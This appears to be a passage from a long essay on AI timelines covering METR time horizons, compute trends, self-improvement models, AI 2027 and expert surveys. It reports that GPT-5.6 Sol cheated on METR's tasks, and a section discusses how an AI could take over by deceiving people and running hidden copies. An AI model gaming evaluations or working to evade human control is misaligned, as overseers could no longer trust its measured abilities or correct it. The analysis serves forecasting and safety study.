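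A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. Under the fitted curve, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or about 9 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower.

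The table applies this to METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the latest it published for a single model in this form. The table assumes a fivefold gap between the thresholds and measures the waits for Sol from June 2026.

| Present 50% horizon | 50% success, four-month doubling | 50% success, seven-month doubling | 80% success, four-month doubling | 80% success, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
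| 16 hours | 14 months | 24 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| Sol, 11.3 hours (cheating fails) | 16 months | 27 months | 25 months | 43 months |
| Sol, 71 hours (cheating left out) | 5 months | 9 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| Sol, over 270 hours (cheating succeeds) | Already passed | Already passed | Under 7 months | Under 12 months |

AI either reached the 50% mark before the summer of 2026 or will reach it in the autumn of 2028, depending on how one scores the cheating and which pace one assumes. Every date in the table still falls before 2031, because under exponential growth even large disagreements about what AI can do now shift the date fairly little. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the central date in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval left out their biggest doubts, which were whether the trend would change and whether it applied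 to real work.

The trend would slow down if computing power grew more slowly, and speed up if AI were trained more on long tasks or helped with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI has begun to help in this way. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

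### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. Forecasters often multiply this rate by the growth in computing power to get the growth in "effective compute". If computing power grows fivefold a year, the middle of Sarma and colleagues' range, and efficiency improves sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year.

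Many forecasts start from computing power because outsiders can see chip sales and data centres. Even the growth in computing power has not been steady. Kwa and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the computing power used in training doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Anyone who extended that rate into the 2020s would have greatly overestimated the computing power used.

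On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. The next day backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most".

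Overestimates of the computing power that past models used affect any forecast based on how much AGI will need and when somebody will have it. If analysts credited a model with three times the operations it used, a requirement for AGI based on that model would also be three times too high. At 30-fold growth a year, the forecast date would be about four months late. Estimates of the growth rate are wrong only if the overestimates have grown or shrunk over time. If they have grown, computing power has increased more slowly than people thought, and algorithms have improved faster.

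Kaplan's account also makes the future harder to predict, because analysts can't forecast new ideas the way they can count data centres under construction, and companies keep their best algorithms secret. A shortage of chips or money would presumably slow progress less than compute-based models imply, but it would still have some effect, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. backslashN noted that the disclosure is bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since developers may not need clusters that large.

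Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had released a similar curve the month before, and both show loss falling over time. Pretraining loss helps predict how strong a model will be when it finishes pretraining, but it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics.

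### Tidy tests and messy work

Benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that questions from many widely used tests have leaked into training data. METR keeps many of its tasks private, which helps prevent leaks, but companies can still train their models on similar tasks.

The gap between tests and jobs is a bigger problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to measure it by giving AI models tasks that Epoch AI, where they work, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November 2026 Hong wrote *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* after testing six models,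 including newer versions of both, none of which met the standard for an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in how useful they are. Fable 5.2 also improved a lot on its predecessor, which scored 65% three weeks earlier, if the graders were equally strict both times. In February an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, had tried to automate parts of his own job, and AI failed every task.

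Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the time horizon more directly. He compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply that the real 80% horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

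Part of that gap may come from how it was measured. The benchmark horizon in Naam's comparison, given in hours, is itself extrapolated from a general index of test scores. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon.

If the gap is real, though, a factor of 33 equals about five doublings, which take 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. So if horizons are growing as fast in real work as on tests, the forecast moves back by two or three years. Kwa and colleagues used the same reasoning when they wrote that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten.

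The more important question is therefore whether real-work horizons are growing as fast, and Naam says they are not. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the gap would widen every year and the dates above would be far too early. However, Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and changing conditions, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting levels. Naam's evidence comes from actual work but covers only four months at one company, while METR's covers years but relies on tasks that were marked automatically, even the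 messier ones. The poor results on judgment in November give Naam some support, though a single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving.

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects to the idea of exponential progress itself. He argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of warming. Doubling the horizon may be a large advance at one point on the scale and a small one at another, as Nguyen and Fithian found for short tasks. This is a good reason not to claim that AI is "getting exponentially smarter". It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when AI will finish month-long software projects, because the date when that happens doesn't depend on the scale used. That forecast assumes only that the horizon will keep growing as it has.

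### What task length says about takeover

A time horizon measures what a model can do when it has clear instructions and nobody is working against it. In a takeover, people would be trying to stop the AI, and it would have to deceive them and recover when they surprised it. It would also have to be very reliable, because a failed attempt to seize power would put everyone on guard, whereas a company can discard the half of an AI's projects that fail. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the fitted curve puts the 99% horizon at about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of a working month could then handle tasks of only about 50 minutes with 99% reliability. METR says it can't measure 99% horizons accurately, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may still be unable to carry out a long plan without a mistake.

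The trend is still somewhat relevant to takeover. An AI could run many copies of itself, and could keep going after failures that nobody noticed. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, would be able to do catastrophic harm. METR also chose tasks that resemble AI research, and AI that automated this research might quickly acquire the abilities that the tasks leave out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses estimates of AI progress to predict when this research will be automated.

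Short time horizons were once a good reason to think that a takeover was years away, since a system that loses track of a project after an hour can't take over. Horizons have since grown, so that reason is now much weaker. But a longer horizon shows only that an AI could do more, and the probability of takeover also depends on what it would try to do and whether people would catch it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which spoiled METR's measurement of its horizon, is more relevant to those questions than the measurement would have been.

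## Modelling when AI could automate its own research

Extending the time-horizon trend assumes that AI will keep improving at its present pace. That pace depends on people who write code and choose and run experiments, and AI has begun to do some of this work. If better AI speeds up AI research, the trend will steepen, and extending it at its present rate will give dates that are too late. Several forecasters have built models to estimate how much earlier the dates should be.

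### The brain as a yardstick

The model that dominated the early 2020s left this feedback out. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Nobody had built such a system, so she used the brain as a guide. A brain may perform the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, so it would perform around 10^24 in its first 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Her lowest estimate started from this figure. Her highest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which depended on how much training a neural network the size of a brain would need.

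Cotra then worked out when developers could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after reaching $1 billion in 2025. Her median date was 2050.

Cotra's main premise, that AI would become capable largely through training with more and more computing power, has held up well. Her forecast date now looks perhaps twenty years too late, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. The worst errors were in the growth rates. Together, her three assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while recent estimates of computing power and algorithms imply 30-fold. If the largest training run of 2020 was ten billion times too small, developers would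 close that gap in 2045 at the slower rate and before the end of 2027 at the faster one. The faster rate describes recent years and not the whole period since 2020, but even a rate halfway between the two would bring the date forward by more than a decade.

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report in 2026, later passed on a reader's point about another input in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. The input was Cotra's estimate that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude (some 300 times) less efficient than the brain. An error of that size would shift the date by about six years at the growth rates she assumed, but by less than two at recent rates. The choice of biological starting point therefore matters less when AI progresses faster.

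### Research that speeds up research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement but let AI speed up the research needed to meet it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises how it works. Davidson divided research on AI software and chips into many tasks, and guessed how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from being able to do 20% of them to being able to do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which soon lets AI do still more tasks. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with those two inputs updated the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

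The feedback in these models fits on one line:

growth rate of A = k × R × A^(−d)

A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent d measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If d is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If d is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire, and A grows at a steady rate. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

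growth rate of A = k × A^(1 − d)

and each doubling of A takes b = 2^(d − 1) times as long as the last. If d is below 1, the doublings get faster and faster, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If d is above 1, they get slower, even though no human is holding anything up. The table shows how long it takes to reach various improvements when the first doubling takes six months.

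| Improvement in efficiency | d = 0.5 (b = 0.7) | d = 1 (b = 1) | d = 1.26 (b = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 13 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 32 times | 17 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 1,024 times | 19 months | 5 years | 13 years |

In the first column, all later doublings, however many, would fit into roughly the following month. They would eventually stop, because no software can be infinitely efficient, but efficiency might improve a thousandfold first.

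This example leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, and a company's stock of chips stays the same, doubling the labour multiplies R by only about 1.4. The exponent 1 − d becomes 0.5 − d, and the runaway growth in the first column becomes steady growth. A forecaster's view of how much experiments matter can therefore affect her forecast as much as her view of how clever AI will be.

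### AI 2027 and its critics

The best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might automate its own development during 2027. It has a "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI.

A quantitative model supported the dates. Its first milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon to a guess at the length a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI's help with research along the way. With every input at its median, the result was January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time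 than the last, and September 2028 if not.

A second model covered the period after that. The authors estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by the expected speed-up from AI. Ten years of human research would therefore take three months if AI made research 40 times faster. Each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, as in the first column of the table.

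In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected to the shape of the model's curves, how its results changed with its inputs, and its poor fit with past data.

The first two objections are serious because AI's current abilities should matter a great deal in a forecast of this kind, but they hardly affect the result on the accelerating curve. Each doubling of the horizon in the model took 10% less time than the one before, so all future doublings together can take at most ten times as long as the first. Suppose the first takes four months and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach that level in 31 months, and an AI with a one-second horizon, which can do almost nothing, would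 reach it in 37. With a constant four-month doubling time, they would take 57 and 104 months.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. He had also posted an improved version of the model, which titotal thought met some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland defended the model as the least bad one available. He argued that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and let people like titotal find the faults. He and his co-authors also defended the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds. They reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon must reach infinity at some point.

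That argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve will start to bend, and the forecast date depends heavily on this. Kokotajlo later tried a constant doubling time in the group's next model, and it moved his date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. The case titotal makes about the fit to past data is weaker. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found that titotal demanded too exact a match in several places, and a rough model can miss some old measurements and still be useful. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

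### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, replaced the model at the end of 2025. The new model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace all of a leading company's programmers. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete as well. This also requires what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then until it is far better. The project calls the first of these two levels TED-AI, for "top-expert-dominating", and treats it as AGI, though it is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

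Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the authors give those a range instead of a single value. The computer draws one value from every range, runs the model to get a date, and repeats this many times with new draws. The spread of dates is the forecast. It shows how unsure the authors are about their inputs, but they say that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also can't reflect anything the model leaves out, so Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085.

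The new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one on a like-for-like comparison. Slower AI progress than the authors had expected explains only part of this change, although newspapers took it as the explanation. About one year came from new input values, including slower growth in 80% time horizons. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. The other two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

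The old model had two errors there. It had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder, and it ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. In the equation above, a one-off doubling of R doubles the growth rate at first, but as A rises faster, ideas get harder to find and growth falls back towards its old rate. Growth stays at the higher rate only if the help from AI keeps increasing.

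An explosion was also less certain in the new model. If research taste were the only thing improving once AI did all the research, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, as in the right-hand column of the table. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% of the simulations they got faster at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. These figures leave out growth in computing power, which the full model includes and which speeds up progress. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three.

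### What the authors predicted, and when

The 2027 in AI 2027 is the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, and they never said they were confident of it. Many people misremember the scenario as a prediction that AI would destroy humanity that year, but even in its fatal ending, people die some years after 2027. The most likely year can come well before the median date when a forecast has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, every other year less, and half of the total to the years after 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

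When the new model appeared, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's inputs. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected these errors in January 2026. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January, when he had moved it to December 2030.

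The medians below are for AGI in the strict sense of TED-AI. The April 2026 medians are approximate because the group said only that both had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | AI 2027 published |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model (Lifland) |
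| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; first results of the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating automated coding |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole group) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole group) | METR's report on Anthropic |

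The two men used the same model throughout 2026 and still disagreed by about four years in April, because they chose different inputs.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains the April change. Time horizons were doubling faster than the two forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, though nobody knows how to measure that requirement. By then, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had also compared events with the group's own scenario and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

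Since August the forecasters have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would need to push the dates back. Their earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and they admit that they had not thought much about it.

### How much is AI speeding up research now?

All these models depend on how much AI already speeds up the people who build it, and until recently the evidence on this was poor. In surveys at Anthropic, heavy users of its coding tool reported in September 2025 that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, and by April 2026 staff were reporting about four times. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in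 its February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such speed-ups badly.

Uncertainty about the present speed-up has a large effect on the forecast dates. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple formula in which the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals until coding is about 20 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo assumed a present speed-up of two and a doubling every five months. The extra speed then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which gives an Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from the staff's figure of four gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030.

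Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Kwa tried to infer a research speed-up from the growth in Anthropic's code output, and discussion of his estimate focused on the limit set by work other than coding. If that work takes up half of a researcher's time and AI can't help with it, even instant coding can only double what the researcher gets done.

AI may already be helping with AI research. In the autumn, Anthropic published a graph of the share of its research and development tasks that it had automated over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, without allowing for any further speed-up from automation. However, the share of tasks that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research, because AI may be doing the easiest ones.

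P-Zero Research tested research taste more directly. According to the AI Futures Project, the group's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks whose results can be checked. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, while Kokotajlo kept his, which was already higher. Taste matters in the forecasting models because better-chosen experiments partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the result is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that leading AI models reuse old ideas and stick with their first attempts when they do Epoch's research. The findings may differ because picking good experiments for a set problem is easier than deciding what is worth studying.

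METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing twice as fast as before, and this changed most forecasts. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, where they saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate is uncertain, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

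To double the pace of AI progress, research labour must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates in the last section imply a similar figure. Effective compute that grew 30-fold a year would have to grow 900-fold. If computing power still grew fivefold, algorithms would have to contribute 180-fold instead of sixfold, which is 2.9 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms also depend on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at four to nine times, after allowing for doubt about METR's figure, and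 raises it to about ten to account for diminishing returns. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

A tenfold speed-up here means that a researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is worth more than having nine extra colleagues. Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in two years. She noted that if the acceleration simply continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

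Lifland and colleagues came close to accepting that extrapolation. They took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, so that on this measure actual progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They therefore discarded the simulations that didn't match the new figure, and the rest gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They all now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

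I would put less weight on the February date than on the others.

This result comes from the few runs of a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong, and the authors could not determine why. The December revision had reduced the modelled effect of AI on research before full automation, and METR's figure suggests that the reduction was too large. But much of the evidence behind that figure is redacted, and a true speed-up nearer 1.4 would have been much less at odds with the model's predictions.

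Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but raised two further doubts in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One is that Anthropic may have been using more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training runs that METR ruled out. More experiments would raise R in the equation without help from AI, and that part of the acceleration would not be self-reinforcing.

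His other doubt concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up research also makes AI reach that level sooner. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step. They think the need to gather data will delay AI in fields where results are slow or hard to judge, and that faster research inside an AI company would not remove the delay. METR studied only how fast AI was improving at Anthropic, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its report is weak evidence against their view.

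## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Even the most detailed of these models depends on its authors' guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and got dates about four years apart. Asking more people can help because individual mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but a mistake that most of the group shares remains. The answer also depends on who is in the group and, more than one might expect, on the exact wording of the question.

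### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and published in a journal in 2025. They contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Each person answered only some of the questions, so the researchers could test different wordings on similar groups.

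When 1,714 people were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When 774 people were asked the same about every *occupation*, their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart. People asked about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have pictured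 robots, or ignored the instruction about adoption. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks, so fear of a war or a similar disaster could also explain part of the gap.

A smaller change, to the format of the question, also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

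Comparing surveys that used the same wording avoids this problem. The 50% date for all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers clearly came to expect capable AI sooner, but since their opinions shifted so far in about a year, they probably weren't firm to begin with.

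The survey also asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in three versions.

| Cause in the question | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers were. The wording in the last row probably brought a specific and vivid danger to mind. An earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite found a much larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly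 six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

None of the three versions of the question asked about the next ten years. Adding a 100-year limit hardly changed the answers, so either respondents thought nearly all the risk would come within a century or they paid little attention to the limit. Anyone who uses the 5% to support a forecast for 2036 has to guess how much of that risk falls in the next decade.

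AI researchers know the technology, but many know little about the arguments for extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, and found that their opinions fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. The least worried participants knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests explaining these ideas better, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether learning about them makes people worry or worry leads people to learn about them. Only 10% of the people he invited took part, and most of the safety researchers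 who did came from a single fellowship programme.

### LEAP

The researcher survey is now three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about once a month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In April and May 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.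 If they do, the median expert expected it to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. An expert who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and wouldn't give it a 50% chance until the late 2050s. Lifland's group gave it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Definitions can't easily explain this difference, because the group's AGI has to beat the top experts, which is a higher bar than LEAP's very good professionals. Timing may explain some of it, because LEAP asked its experts half a year before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

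The panel also seems to have underestimated how fast AI was already improving. Its experts' median forecast was that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the institute's next round, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for two futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert's estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold difference, which is right for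 2050, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. To get one overall probability, a reader would first have to estimate how likely each future is.

Even in the faster scenario, the 5% for 2050 is half of Hubinger's minimum of 10% for 2036, and his figure was for the death of everyone. The LEAP question, however, doesn't count takeovers that leave most people alive. Panellists who expected lower risk often argued that smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act. The same panel expects great benefits from rapid progress, including about ten more years of life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

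The institute misreported some of LEAP's first results in 2025. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI's development. The average answer was 23%, and the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose that description. The institute changed its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the mistake, which titotal later explained in full.

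### The AI safety leaders

People who work on these dangers full time give earlier dates and higher risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, polled people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and 73% gave a date of 2035 or earlier. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Several said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

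The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover every cause, though most respondents presumably had AI in mind. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought that losing power might not make the future bad. Another said that a future in which human preferences still had a major influence would not count as disempowerment.

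Critics objected that the poll's results depended on who was invited. One complained that the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by leading believers to read, and then report that leaders in the field agree. The critic guessed that the guests represent about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the meeting selects for people who are concerned, but thought many guests had answered before reading the memos.

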